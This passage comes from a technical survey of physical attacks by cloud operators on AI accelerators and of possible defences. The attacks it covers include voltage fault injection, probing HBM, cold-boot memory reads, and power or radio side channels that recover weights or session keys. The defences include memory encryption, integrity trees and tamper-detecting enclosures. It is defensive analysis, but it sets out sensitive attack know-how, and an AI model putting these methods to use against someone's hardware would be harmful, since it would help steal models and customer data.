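The simplest defence is to make the chip harder to reach. After the Tegra attack, NVIDIA suggested covering sensitive parts of the board with resistant epoxy or fixed metal shields, and building capacitors into the board to smooth out voltage drops. These measures could stop a technician on a short visit, but Bittner and colleagues point out that a determined attacker could move the chip to a custom board without them. A cloud operator with spare cards could practise this.

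Encrypting the commands that a chip sends to its voltage regulator wouldn't help much, because the operator could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator into the chip would prevent that but leave the chip vulnerable to electromagnetic pulses.

A glitch detector senses the disturbance itself and shuts the chip down. NVIDIA has patented a design in which circuits on one power supply monitor the voltage of another, so that a voltage drop doesn't interfere with the circuit meant to detect it. Both 2021 teams considered this promising, but warned that some voltage patterns might cause errors without triggering the detector. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) proposes monitors spread across the chip to detect timing errors. It also cites an Intel encryption circuit designed to catch 99.1 to 99.99% of errors. If the missed errors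 were as useful to an attacker as the others, the attacker would need about 110 to 10,000 times as many tries.

Repeating a check is cheaper, because it can be done in software. If a fault skips one check with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a second check fails independently, the attacker needs both faults in the same start-up:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

At ten seconds per attempt, a second check raises the average wait for a successful attack from 2.8 hours to about 116 days. Using 100 cards cuts that to a little over a day. The second check probably adds less delay than these figures suggest, because the two faults aren't independent. An attacker who has learned the timing of one check can often predict the other, and Bittner and colleagues cite an attack that used several faults in a row against a microcontroller.

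Software can also store "valid" and "invalid" as numbers that differ in many bits, so that a single flipped bit can't turn one into the other. It can also count its steps to detect a skipped instruction. Bittner and colleagues found most of these techniques in leaked start-up code for a revised version of the X2's predecessor. The X2 didn't have them, so NVIDIA knew about these defences but didn't use them consistently.

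Hardware can limit the damage from a successful fault by keeping keys unreadable. On AMD's Secure Processor, Buhren and Krachenfels could use the root key that protects encrypted firmware but couldn't read it, because it never left the encryption hardware. If an identity key were stored this way, an operator could sign false reports only on the chip under attack, and only while controlling it. By contrast, an operator could copy the signing secrets that AMD's start-up code exposed and forge reports from anywhere.

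A second root of trust would check the first. In *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) propose building one into the silicon base that connects the separate chips inside a package. They designed it mainly to protect against malicious chips from other suppliers, but the base could also hold sensors to detect physical attacks. They estimate that its traffic checks cause an average slowdown of about 4%.

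Against an operator, the benefit of a second root of trust depends on its separation from the first. If the two share a power supply, one voltage drop could disturb both, and if the second sits on the circuit board, the operator can replace it. A second root inside the package, with its own power supply and identity key, would be a much stronger obstacle. Customers could then demand a signature from each root, and to forge a report, an operator would have to extract both keys from the same accelerator.

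## The chip package: probing its memory and measuring its emissions

An operator could try to read the plaintext inside a chip directly, without causing the chip to make errors. On an H100, the package is the last barrier, because anyone who reaches the HBM without going through the chip bypasses the chip's access control. An operator could break into the package, or leave it closed and measure its power use, heat and radio emissions.

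### Thousands of short wires

HBM has no slot where an attacker could insert an interposer. *BOLT* (2025), a design for private database lookups on accelerators, contrasts the exposed board wiring of ordinary memory with HBM, which connects to the processor through a layer of silicon inside the package. Engineers also call this layer an interposer, but it is part of the product rather than a device built by an attacker.

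TechInsights (2025), a company that takes chips apart and analyses them, found eight HBM stacks in the B200's package. Each stack has eight memory chips with a controller chip underneath. The HBM standard gives each stack 1,024 data wires, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module (not counting error correction), so a B200 has

8 × 1,024 = 8,192 data wires

At a total of 8 TB per second, each wire carries about 7.8 billion bits per second. They are only millimetres long and run inside the silicon layer on which the processor and the stacks sit face down.

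A tap on one wire would yield 1/8,192 of the data. An attacker who wants the weights could tap the wires one at a time, because the accelerator reads the weights from HBM every time it runs the model. The attacker could record a different wire during each run and then combine the bits, but would still need to make contact with thousands of wires without breaking the accelerator.

### Opening a package that has to keep working

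Laboratories that investigate why chips fail already have tools that an attacker could use to read out logic and memory. Knechtel and colleagues name two, but give no price, duration or success rate for either. Ion-beam milling uses a narrow beam of charged atoms to cut into a chip at a chosen spot, so a probe can reach a buried wire. Electro-optical probing does less damage because it shines an infrared laser through the back of the chip, and the reflected light changes slightly with the voltage in the transistors it hits.

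Published attacks have gone through the back of the chip and have used optical probing. *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* (2020) cites an optical probing attack on the encryption of an FPGA, a chip whose logic its owner can reconfigure.

Getting a view of the silicon may be easier than the rest of the attack. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) note in *Kraken*, a study of radio emissions from GPUs, that a chip mounted face down can easily be exposed without chemical etching. This reveals the back of the processor, but the HBM wires are still buried underneath, so a laser would have to target the transistors in the processor that send and receive the HBM data. The controller chips in the HBM stacks would be harder to see because eight memory chips lie on top of them.

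The processor also has to run and stay cool while a laser is pointed at the place where its heatsink normally sits. Its transistors are much smaller than the laser's spot, so the light would pick up signals from several at once. These signals are faint and usually have to be averaged over many repetitions, which again suits weights better than prompts, because weights are reused and prompts change.

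Gu and colleagues exclude these attacks from their threat model partly because they are likely to destroy the chip. This is a weaker obstacle for an operator than for a thief with one stolen card. The operator can open the package before any customer uses it, check that the accelerator still works, and only then rent it out. If nine out of ten cards died during preparation, the operator would need on average

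1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 cards

for each one that survived. The failures would cost money but no customer data. Attestation probably wouldn't expose the surviving card, because the report covers firmware and settings. The technical difficulty remains, and it is the better reason to think that such attacks are rare.

### After the power goes off

DRAM holds its charge longer after a power cut if it is cold, so in a cold-boot attack on a server, an attacker can chill a memory module, cut the power, and read the module in another machine. Wang and Oswald raise this as a possibility for GPU memory but report no experiment.

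HBM makes the second half of the attack difficult. If the attacker restarts the same H100, the memory stays locked until the firmware has wiped it. To move a stack to other equipment, the attacker first has to detach it from the package. Melting the solder would heat the cells and make them lose their charge faster, and cutting the stack free would probably take much longer than the charge lasts.

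The charge in the memory cells might last through a quick restart. ColumnDisturb describes tests in which HBM2 chips went without refresh for up to four seconds and individual bit flips could still be counted, so much of the data evidently survived. The defence therefore depends mainly on the wipe. If an operator could use a voltage fault to skip the wipe and then run its own firmware, it could read the old contents through the accelerator's normal circuits. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this on an H100.

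A few wrong bits might not matter to someone stealing a model. Wang and Oswald describe machine-learning programs on GPUs as resilient to random faults. The most damaging errors would also be easy to find. Horvath and colleagues found that every weight in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small public language model, was between −1 and 1, so a bit flip that turned 0.5 into 32,768 would be obvious.

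### No public demonstration

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated reading or altering the HBM of a working accelerator with physical probes. TechInsights photographed the inside of a B200, which shows that a commercial laboratory can open the package and identify its parts. But photographing a chip is much easier than reading live data from it, because the chip doesn't have to keep working.

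The lack of a demonstration suggests that HBM is much harder to tap than DDR memory, which university groups have attacked several times with cheap equipment. If a $1,000 device worked on HBM, someone would probably have published it by now.

The lack of published attacks is weaker evidence about what an operator with a large budget could do. A university group would have to risk accelerators that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and because the chip makers exclude these attacks from their security promises, a success would not count as a vulnerability. The companies that design, build and analyse advanced packages have the most experience with them, but little reason to publish a method of attack. Probing HBM is probably expensive and specialised, but there is no good evidence that it is impossible.

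### Memory chips on the circuit board

Some accelerators and CPUs keep their memory outside the package, where its wires are easier to reach. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of GDDR7, a type of graphics memory. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell PCB with double-sided 96GB GDDR7 detailed*, the card has 32 memory chips of 3 GB each, half on each side of the circuit board. The chips are soldered on, so an attacker can't simply insert a device into a slot.

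NVIDIA encrypts this traffic in confidential mode. Its 2025 release notes don't mention check values or freshness, so customers can't assume that the card would detect old or altered data. The notes also don't name the encryption mode. If it is deterministic, the weights would probably be safe from a dictionary attack, just as they are in host memory. Prompts could be slightly more exposed, because an operator who suspected that a customer had sent a particular prompt could submit it again and look for matching ciphertext. This would work only if both submissions produced identical data at the same address, which is unlikely on a busy service.

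It is less clear whether Vera, the CPU in NVIDIA's newest racks, encrypts its memory. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Vera has 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory type, but NVIDIA doesn't mention this memory in its list of the rack's protections. Vera probably does encrypt it, since an attacker could otherwise read its confidential VMs with a simple tap, which Intel and AMD already prevent.

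| Product | Memory | Location | Documented encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM3 | Inside the package | None |
| B200 | HBM3E | Inside the package | None from NVIDIA |
| RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7 | On the circuit board | Yes; integrity and freshness not mentioned |
| Vera CPU | LPDDR5X | Outside the package | Likely but not confirmed |
| Intel and AMD host CPUs | DDR5 | In slots | Yes, deterministic and without freshness |

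### How a signal gives away a weight

An operator can measure a chip's power use and radio emissions from outside, without touching the memory. The chip uses slightly more power whenever a stored bit changes between 0 and 1, and the changing current gives off radio waves. Both measurements therefore depend slightly on the numbers in the calculation.

Correlation power analysis uses this to test guesses about a secret weight. The attacker needs to know the inputs to a calculation and make many recordings of the signal, called traces. For every possible value of the weight, the attacker predicts how many bits would change and checks which prediction best fits the traces.

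Suppose a register starts at zero and the chip then overwrites it with the product of an input and a secret weight. The number of bits that change equals the number of 1s in the product.

| Input | Changed bits if the weight is 3 | Changed bits if the weight is 5 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 6.9 |

The measurements rise and fall with the first set of predictions, so the weight is 3. On a real GPU, thousands of other calculations happen at the same time and obscure the one of interest. As a rule of thumb, an attacker needs four times as many traces when the correlation is half as strong.

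### Kraken at the chip's surface

Horvath and colleagues made their strongest measurements on a Jetson Orin Nano, whose silicon is exposed. They held a probe close to the chip while it ran a tiny image-recognition network. They recovered all 288 weights in the network's first layer, which had 32 filters with nine weights each.

BarraCUDA, earlier work on a similar device, attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores and needed millions of traces. Horvath and colleagues attacked the Tensor Cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic in large models. They report two different averages for the number of traces their method needed, 300,000 and 100,000, and a best case of about 10,000.

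The improvement came from a better prediction of the signal. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and within a group the same weight multiplies several inputs at once. Instead of predicting the effect of one result, Horvath and colleagues added up all the results that used the weight:

P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

Each Hamming distance (HD) is the number of bits that change when a new result overwrites an old one. The researchers also combined measurements from different moments, because the network reuses the same weight as its filter moves across the image.

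This experiment gave the attacker an important advantage, which was control over the inputs. Each result depended on four weights, so Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero. That left a single 8-bit weight with 256 possible values. Without this trick, the attacker would have to guess all four weights together, with

256⁴ ≈ 4.3 billion

possible combinations.

### Kraken from a metre away

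The second experiment used an ordinary RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B. Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna either 25 cm from the chip or 100 cm away behind glass, and tuned the receiver to the GPU's clock frequency.

Each token appeared as a separate block in the signal, and a larger batch (more prompts processed together) made each block longer. An operator gains little from this, because it can already estimate an answer's length from the timing of PCIe transfers.

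The signal also depended on the data. Horvath and colleagues compared traces recorded with a fixed input to traces recorded with random inputs, and found a clear difference after 50,000 traces. They used 300,000 traces in a similar test in which they changed a single weight. These tests show that the signal leaks information, but they don't recover that information.

For the recovery test at 100 cm, Horvath and colleagues used 4,000 different inputs and repeated each one 500 times, for a total of 2 million traces. They targeted one weight in each of three matrices and assumed they already knew the seven weights before each target. This left 5,106 candidates for each target. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Half as many traces gave better results at 25 cm without the glass.

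The experiment identified one weight and narrowed two others down to a few candidates, with a lot of help. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak at this distance is not yet practical. An operator could get much closer than a metre but would face other problems, because a typical server has eight accelerators giving off similar signals, and each one usually processes many customers' prompts together.

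### From one weight to eight billion

Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, point out that a cryptographic key is short and has a fixed length, while a neural network can have billions of weights that leak differently from layer to layer. The main obstacle is the number of guesses the attacker has to make. The number of traces matters less, because the attacker can search the same traces for many weights.

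On the RTX 4090, each result that the GPU stored depended on eight weights. Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker who doesn't know the other seven would face up to 2⁴⁴ possibilities for each weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that makes

8 × 10⁹ × 2⁴⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ guesses

If the attacker checked each guess against 4,000 averaged traces, this would take about 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 7 × 10²³, so stealing the weights this way would take nearly 800 times as much computation as training a new model.

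Even that estimate assumes that the attacker can hold the contribution of the other seven weights constant. A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker can't choose arbitrary numerical inputs by writing prompts. Horvath and colleagues suggest that holding the contribution constant might require laser faults or an attack on the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores.

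If the attacker could isolate single weights, with 5,106 candidates for each, the same model would need only about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which one modern accelerator could do in minutes. The attacker would still have to know the inputs. For a secret model, the numbers that represent each token are among the unknown weights, and the inputs to each later layer depend on the layers before it, so mistakes would accumulate.

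Horvath and colleagues consider a more modest target, a public model that a company has adapted with LoRA. This method leaves the original weights alone and trains two narrow matrices to add to them. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a typical LoRA adapter might have

2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 weights

instead of 4.2 million. The attacker already knows the original model, including how it represents each token. This is the most plausible case for weight theft by radio emission, although the experiment didn't recover a LoRA adapter.

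### Energon and the design of a model

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a model's design rather than recover its weights. In their main tests, they read the built-in power and temperature sensors of an NVIDIA A40, a data-center GPU, about seven times a second. They used ordinary software and attached no equipment.

Different models produced recognisably different power curves. A language model that translates text draws more power as its output grows, so its curve climbs in steps. Larger models produced higher curves. Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded 100 two-minute traces of each model and trained a small neural network to tell the models apart.

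The method identified the right family of language models 89% of the time on average. But the test covered only eight models in four families, and four of the eight belonged to the same family, so always guessing that family would have been right about half the time. Within two of the families, the method identified the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another) every time. It worked nearly as well when other programs were running on the same GPU.

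The method chooses from a list of models that the attacker has already measured, so it can't describe an unfamiliar design in full. It also can't recover weights, because it takes too few readings. A two-minute trace contains about 840 power readings, so 100 traces contain 84,000. The largest T5 model in the test has about 3 billion weights, or about 36,000 for each of those readings.

Knowing the design can still help an attacker. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained a substitute with the same number of layers and attention heads as a translation model, and its output closely matched the original's. They also used substitutes for two image-recognition models to create images that fooled the original models about 93% of the time. But the attacker still has to train the substitute, so knowing the design reduces guesswork but saves little of the cost of making a model.

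| Experiment | Hardware | Measurement | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken, close up | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe at the exposed chip | About 10,000 to 300,000 | All 288 weights in one layer of a tiny network |
| Kraken, at a distance | RTX 4090 | Antenna 100 cm away, through glass | 2 million | One weight identified and two narrowed down, with seven neighbours known |
| Energon | A40 | The GPU's own sensors | 100 per model | Model family 89% of the time; no weights |

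### What confidential mode would change

None of these tests used a GPU in confidential mode. The Jetson, the RTX 4090 and the A40 don't have one.

NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that users should disable sensor readings for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. This would stop another customer from repeating their attack, but an operator can still get the same information by putting a meter on the power supplies, which it owns. A meter may also take readings far more often than seven times a second.

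Confidential mode switches off the H100's performance counters, but this does not protect against an antenna or a power meter either. The chip performs the same kind of arithmetic on plaintext with or without confidential mode, so its emissions probably still depend on the weights. It is unknown how strong the signal is on such a large chip, under a heatsink and among seven similar accelerators.

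The papers propose countermeasures but don't measure any. Horvath and colleagues suggest metal shielding against a distant antenna, which would work against a passer-by but not against an operator who can remove the shield. For measurements at the chip, they suggest shuffling the order of the calculations or masking them. Masking splits a secret weight *w* into two parts with a random number *r*:

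w·x = (w − r)·x + r·x

The chip changes *r* each time, so neither product alone has a steady relationship to *w*. The chip also has to do at least twice as many multiplications. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose limiting access to the sensors and randomly switching between several versions of a model so that its power curve varies.

### The session key as a smaller target

Prompts are harder than weights to recover by averaging, because a customer may send a prompt only once. However, Mohammadi and colleagues cite experiments on FPGAs in which attackers reconstructed input images from power measurements without knowing the network's weights. Nobody appears to have done this with a language model's prompt on a large GPU.

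An operator who wanted both prompts and weights might do better to measure the accelerator's encryption circuits. Power analysis can usually recover an AES key one byte at a time. A session key has 32 bytes with 256 possible values each, so that means testing

32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses

instead of 2²⁵⁶. There would be plenty of material to measure. Decrypting a 16 GB model in 16-byte blocks takes about a billion operations, all under the same key unless the software replaces it. With the key, a recording of the PCIe traffic would yield every weight without error.

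Horvath and colleagues cite earlier work that attacked AES through radio emissions at a distance, but neither they nor Chaudhuri and colleagues tried such an attack on an accelerator's session keys. It might fail, because the encryption circuits are a tiny part of a very noisy chip, and designers of such circuits have known about power analysis since the 1990s and may have masked them. But the session key is only 32 bytes, which makes it a more realistic target for these measurements than the weights of a large model.

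## Proposed defences and what they cost

An operator who got inside the package of an H100 would find the weights in HBM in plaintext. If the chip encrypted its HBM and verified everything it read back, the operator would find only ciphertext and couldn't alter it undetected. Researchers have designed accelerators that do this, and some also avoid relying on the host's memory. These designs don't prevent fault injection or hide emissions, because the chip still computes on plaintext.

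Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed 51 designs in *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (2026) and found that many can't withstand physical attacks because they don't encrypt memory. Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, for example, assumed in *ACAI* (2023) that nobody can probe the accelerator's own memory. Their design lets an accelerator share memory directly with a confidential VM on Arm processors. On a simulator, this added an average of 0.7 times the normal running time, compared with 49 times for encryption in software.

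### Proving that data is fresh

Suppose an accelerator writes a 64-byte block *P* to HBM. It can encrypt the block much as AES-GCM does, using a version number *v* that goes up by one with every write:

C = P ⊕ AES_K(address, v)

It also stores a check value computed from *C*, the address and *v*. The chip can work out the AES term while the ciphertext is still on its way from memory, so decryption adds little delay.

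The original SGX gave each 64-byte block of memory a version number to detect old data, and protected the version numbers with a tree whose root never left the chip. An accelerator would need the same kind of tree, because 80 GB of HBM contains 1.25 billion such blocks, far too many for their version numbers to fit on the chip.

In early designs, the tree covered the entire memory. According to *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020), Rogers and colleagues realised that the tree only has to cover the version numbers, because each block's check value already depends on its version number. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) reports that this 2007 design cut the storage overhead from 33.5% to 21.5% and the slowdown from 12.1% to 1.8%.

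For an accelerator with 80 GB of HBM, an 8-byte check value for each 64-byte block takes

80 GB / 64 × 8 = 10 GB

The tree takes about as much again. Intel's original SGX packed eight version numbers and their check value into 64 bytes. At that rate the lowest level of the tree needs another 10 GB, and each higher level needs an eighth of the level below:

10 + 1.25 + 0.16 + … ≈ 11.4 GB

The total is 21.4 GB. If it all has to fit into the same 80 GB, only about 63 GB remains for the customer's data.

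The tree also adds delay. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) simulated trees in which four levels covered 128 MB and each further level covered eight times as much. At that rate, an 80 GB accelerator would need eight levels. *SecScale* (2024) describes the delay from extra levels as a problem for large memories, and Intel dropped the tree from its server CPUs partly for this reason.

### Why neural networks can use large tiles

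The simplest way to save space is to protect more data with each check value. With one 8-byte value for every 4,096-byte tile, the check values take

80 GB / 4,096 × 8 ≈ 156 MB

instead of 10 GB. The chip can verify a tile only after reading all of it. A CPU that jumps around in memory would waste most of that reading, but a neural network multiplies whole matrices, and an accelerator fetches them in long stretches and in a known order. It was going to read the rest of the tile anyway.

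The regular order also lets the chip calculate most version numbers instead of storing them. In MGX, a design by Hua and colleagues, all the weights share one version number because they don't change while the model is running. Sharing is safe because the AES input also includes each block's address, so no two blocks have the same input.

Each layer of the network also writes intermediate results, normally once per input. MGX builds the version number for these results from the input number and the layer number. Layer 12's results for input 1,000 get the version (1000, 12), and the chip checks for that version when the next layer reads them. If an operator replaced them with layer 12's results from input 999, the check would fail. Two small counters on the chip replace the stored version numbers, so the tree is no longer necessary.

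Hua and colleagues tested MGX by simulating an open-source accelerator running four image-recognition networks. MGX slowed the accelerator by less than 1%, while a tree-based design slowed it by 15% when running a network and 24% when training one. The training figure is a rough estimate because the accelerator couldn't train, so the researchers approximated the extra work.

### Removing the host from the trusted parts

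*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, goes further by having the customer agree on a session key directly with the accelerator. The host only schedules the work, and no instruction it can send makes the accelerator output secrets in plaintext. An interposer on the host's memory would therefore capture neither the session key nor the model.

The host supplies the version number that the accelerator uses to read intermediate results. If the number is wrong, the accelerator reads noise instead of the data. With integrity protection on, the accelerator also signs a record of the instructions it received, so the customer can detect whether the host changed them.

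Hua and colleagues' FPGA prototype of GuardNN encrypted memory but did not verify its integrity, and ran up to 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator. They only simulated the version with integrity protection. The paper's text gives that version's average overhead as 1.05%, but its comparison table lists 1.05 times the normal running time for one network, which is a 5% overhead. The higher figure is more likely, since the passage that gives 1.05% also gives the tree-based design's figure as a multiple.

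*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence for AI processors that share a chip and main memory with a CPU. It kept one version number for each tensor (a block of numbers such as a weight matrix) in the CPU's TEE, where a small conventional tree protected these numbers. In simulation, this ran 7.5 to 10% faster than a tree over the whole memory.

TNPU would be risky on today's servers because an operator with a DDRop interposer might restore an old list of version numbers along with the old data. MGX avoids this by keeping its counters on the accelerator.

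### When access is irregular

If a program needs only 64 bytes from a 4,096-byte tile, the accelerator has to read 64 times as much data as it uses. Changing those 64 bytes takes more work because the whole tile shares one version number. The accelerator has to read and verify the old tile, re-encrypt all of it under a new version, and write it back.

Even regular programs can read data they don't need when one layer divides its data differently from the next. Suppose a layer writes an 8 × 8 grid of values and the next layer reads a 5 × 5 square from it. If each check value covers a 4 × 4 block, a square in the corner overlaps all four blocks, so the accelerator reads 64 values to use 25. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite case, in which each block holds only 1 × 2 values and the accelerator reads just 30 values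 but has to handle 15 check values.

*Seculator* (2022) argues that GuardNN's 512-byte blocks force the next layer to read data in the order the previous layer wrote it, which is impractical for many image-recognition networks.

Two designs from 2026 choose the blocks by analysing the whole network before it runs. One of them, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), also combines all the check values in a layer by exclusive-or and keeps only the result. *SeDA* (2025) uses a similar hierarchy of values for blocks, layers and the whole model. Exclusive-or gives the same result in any order, so in a simple version of this scheme an operator could swap two tiles unnoticed. Xuan and colleagues prevent this by including each block's position in its check value.

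With combined check values, the accelerator computes on data it hasn't verified yet, so it must hold back its output until the check is complete. If one value covers the whole model, the check isn't complete until the end of the run.

The November 2026 design, Seculor, reduced the traffic for check values by 91.2% and improved performance by 50.2% on average compared with earlier secure designs. These figures don't measure its overhead relative to an unprotected accelerator.

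| Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Simulation | Less than 1% slower |
| GuardNN, encryption only | FPGA prototype | Up to 3.1% slower |
| GuardNN with integrity | Simulation | Probably about 5% slower |
| TNPU | Simulation | 7.5 to 10% faster than a tree-based design |
| Hardware-software co-design, February 2026 | Simulation | Almost no slowdown |
| Seculor, November 2026 | Simulation | 50.2% better than earlier secure designs |

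### From small networks to an H100

Most of these tests used image-recognition networks and slow memory. The February 2026 study simulated a server accelerator with 20 GB per second of memory bandwidth, and a B200 has about 400 times as much. The share of bandwidth that check values use should still carry over, because it depends only on their size. An 8-byte value for every 64 bytes adds

8 / 64 = 12.5%

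to the traffic, and the February study measured 12.51% for MGX with 64-byte blocks. With 4,096-byte tiles the figure would be about 0.2%. This matters for language models, which often spend more time waiting for weights from HBM than calculating.

The encryption circuits are harder to scale. Hua and colleagues estimated that 344 small AES engines could keep up with the memory of Google's first TPU, at 272 billion bits per second, and would add 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power use. Keeping up with the B200's 8 TB per second would take about 65,000 of these engines. In the old 28-nanometre process used for the estimate, they would cover about 200 square millimetres and draw about 250 watts. A modern process would reduce both figures considerably, but the added area and power wouldn't be trivial.

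The February 2026 design is meant to avoid this by deriving several encryption pads from one AES engine with extra exclusive-or gates. This saves a lot of silicon, but it deserves close scrutiny from cryptographers because, if two pads had a fixed relationship, an attacker could combine the ciphertexts made with them and learn something about the plaintexts.

Language models also have less regular data than the networks in these tests. While a model generates an answer, it keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, which grows by one entry with each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the keys for one token take 2,048 bytes in each layer, so a 4,096-byte tile would hold two tokens' keys and the accelerator would have to encrypt the tile again when the second token arrived. Tiles of 2,048 bytes would avoid this and still need only about 313 MB of check values. But requests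 vary in length, and Seculor, by Xuan and colleagues, leaves variable lengths to future work.

Some models also skip most of their weights when processing each token. One version of Qwen 3 has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token. A single check value per layer would force the accelerator to read weights it didn't need, so such a model would need a separate check value for each part it can skip.

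None of these problems looks fundamental. A data-center accelerator could probably protect its weights with a slowdown of a few percent and additional silicon. Protecting everything else in HBM would be harder on a GPU, because customers can write programs that access memory in any order.

### CloakLM: shuffling instead of encrypting

Customers can't add encryption circuits to a finished chip. *CloakLM* proposes using software alone to make stolen memory less useful. The software leaves the weights in plaintext but scatters them, so someone who copies the raw memory doesn't know which piece belongs where.

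The software loads the model's layers in random order. It moves the weights to random 2 MB pages of the accelerator's memory and can reshuffle them later. It also fills the PCIe bus with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying memory through it.

In tests on NVIDIA L40S cards with models of 8 to 30 billion weights, researchers could reassemble up to 11 GB of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours without CloakLM. With it, they couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in that time. Dummy traffic raised the time to copy a 48 GB model from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per GB, but the models then ran at normal speed.

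CloakLM was also tested against a PCIe tap emulated in software. The attack copied an unprotected yes-or-no classifier without loss, but CloakLM reduced the copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than random guessing.

CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy, so its threat model excludes a cloud operator, who controls the hypervisor. The paper acknowledges that anyone who can read the page mappings can defeat this kind of defence, and describes the goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

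A customer could run CloakLM inside a confidential VM to keep the hypervisor out. Shuffling the pages might then hinder an attacker who had reached the HBM in a laboratory. But GPUs normally keep their page tables in the same memory, so a complete dump would probably include the map needed to put the pages back in order.

The test attack was also crude, because it tried complete orderings of the pieces. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which have

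32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

possible orders. An attacker who can place one page at a time has a much easier job. If the secret model is an adapted version of a public one, most of its pages should closely resemble pages of the original. A 16 GB model has about 8,000 pages, so comparing every stolen page with every public one would take 64 million comparisons, which is a small job for one computer. A completely secret model would be harder to reassemble.

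CloakLM is useful against another customer or a compromised neighbouring machine that manages to copy memory. It offers little protection against an operator.

### Enclosures, inspections and guards

The physical alternative is to stop people from reaching the wires. Banks keep important keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers inside tamper-detecting enclosures. A typical enclosure has a mesh of fine conductors around the circuit board. If someone drills through the mesh, a battery-powered circuit detects the break and erases the keys. The highest level of the US standard FIPS 140-3 requires this kind of response to an intrusion from any direction, along with protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

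An enclosure like this could stop many of the attacks on AI servers, but it would have to surround much more than the accelerator. The operator could still fit an interposer at the host's memory modules if the enclosure left them out, or inject faults if it left out the voltage regulators. The enclosure would also need filters to prevent the operator from measuring power use at the cable.

Heat is the main engineering problem. Eight H100s can draw 5,600 watts, far more than a bank's security module, and the cooling system has to carry that heat through the enclosure without leaving a way in for a probe. Replacing a failed memory module would also mean opening the enclosure, erasing its keys, and having someone the customer trusts certify the machine again. A false alarm would interrupt the service, but it would be less serious for the customer's data because the customer could reload the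 model.

Shielding inside the package would be easier to cool. Knechtel and colleagues suggest that chips built in several layers could include shields throughout their wiring. But any interposers the operator placed on DDR memory would still be outside the shielding.

Other measures rely on people. Before a server goes into use, inspectors can compare its boards and memory modules with known good ones, perhaps by X-ray, to find a device that someone planted in transit. Numbered seals can show that someone opened a server. Cameras record who approached it, and a two-person rule bars technicians from working alone.

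These measures all restrain the operator's staff. They restrain the operator itself only if somebody else controls them.

| Measure | Effect on staff | What it would take to restrain the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-detecting enclosure | Erases the keys when someone breaks in | An outside party builds and certifies it, and the operator can't switch it off |
| Inspection before use | Finds devices planted earlier | The customer's inspectors do it, and nobody can open the machine afterwards unnoticed |
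| Seals | Show that someone opened the machine | The customer supplies the seals and checks them |
| Cameras | Record who was there | The recordings go directly to the customer |
| Two-person access | Requires two people to conspire | One of the two works for the customer |

A large AI developer could demand these conditions for a dedicated hall of servers. If it stationed its own guards there or owned the building, it would no longer face an untrusted operator. A hospital that rents one accelerator for an afternoon lacks the leverage to make such demands. Proofs of a machine's location don't help either, because they show whose building the machine is in but not what happens there.

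Enclosures are the most promising of these measures against the operator because they respond automatically. But an operator with spare machines could practise on them for months, as it could on a bare chip.

### What developers and institutes ask for

OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (May 2024) called for accelerators with unique cryptographic identities, so that a developer could encrypt a model for particular chips. The weights would stay encrypted until they reached an accelerator, and only accelerators belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. OpenAI also asked for stricter physical security in data centres, including two-person access, tamper-evident systems, and ways to wipe data remotely after a suspected break-in.

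NVIDIA now sells accelerators with identity keys. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, however, the model's decryption key goes to the confidential VM, whose memory an operator can attack with an interposer. In OpenAI's proposal, the accelerator holds the decryption key, which would keep the key out of the host's memory. GuardNN shows that this can work, at least on a small prototype.

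RAND, a US research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues) the same month. It describes 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 should stop the most capable states when the theft is a top priority for them. The report recommends protecting weights in use with confidential computing, keeping fewer copies of them, and giving fewer people access.

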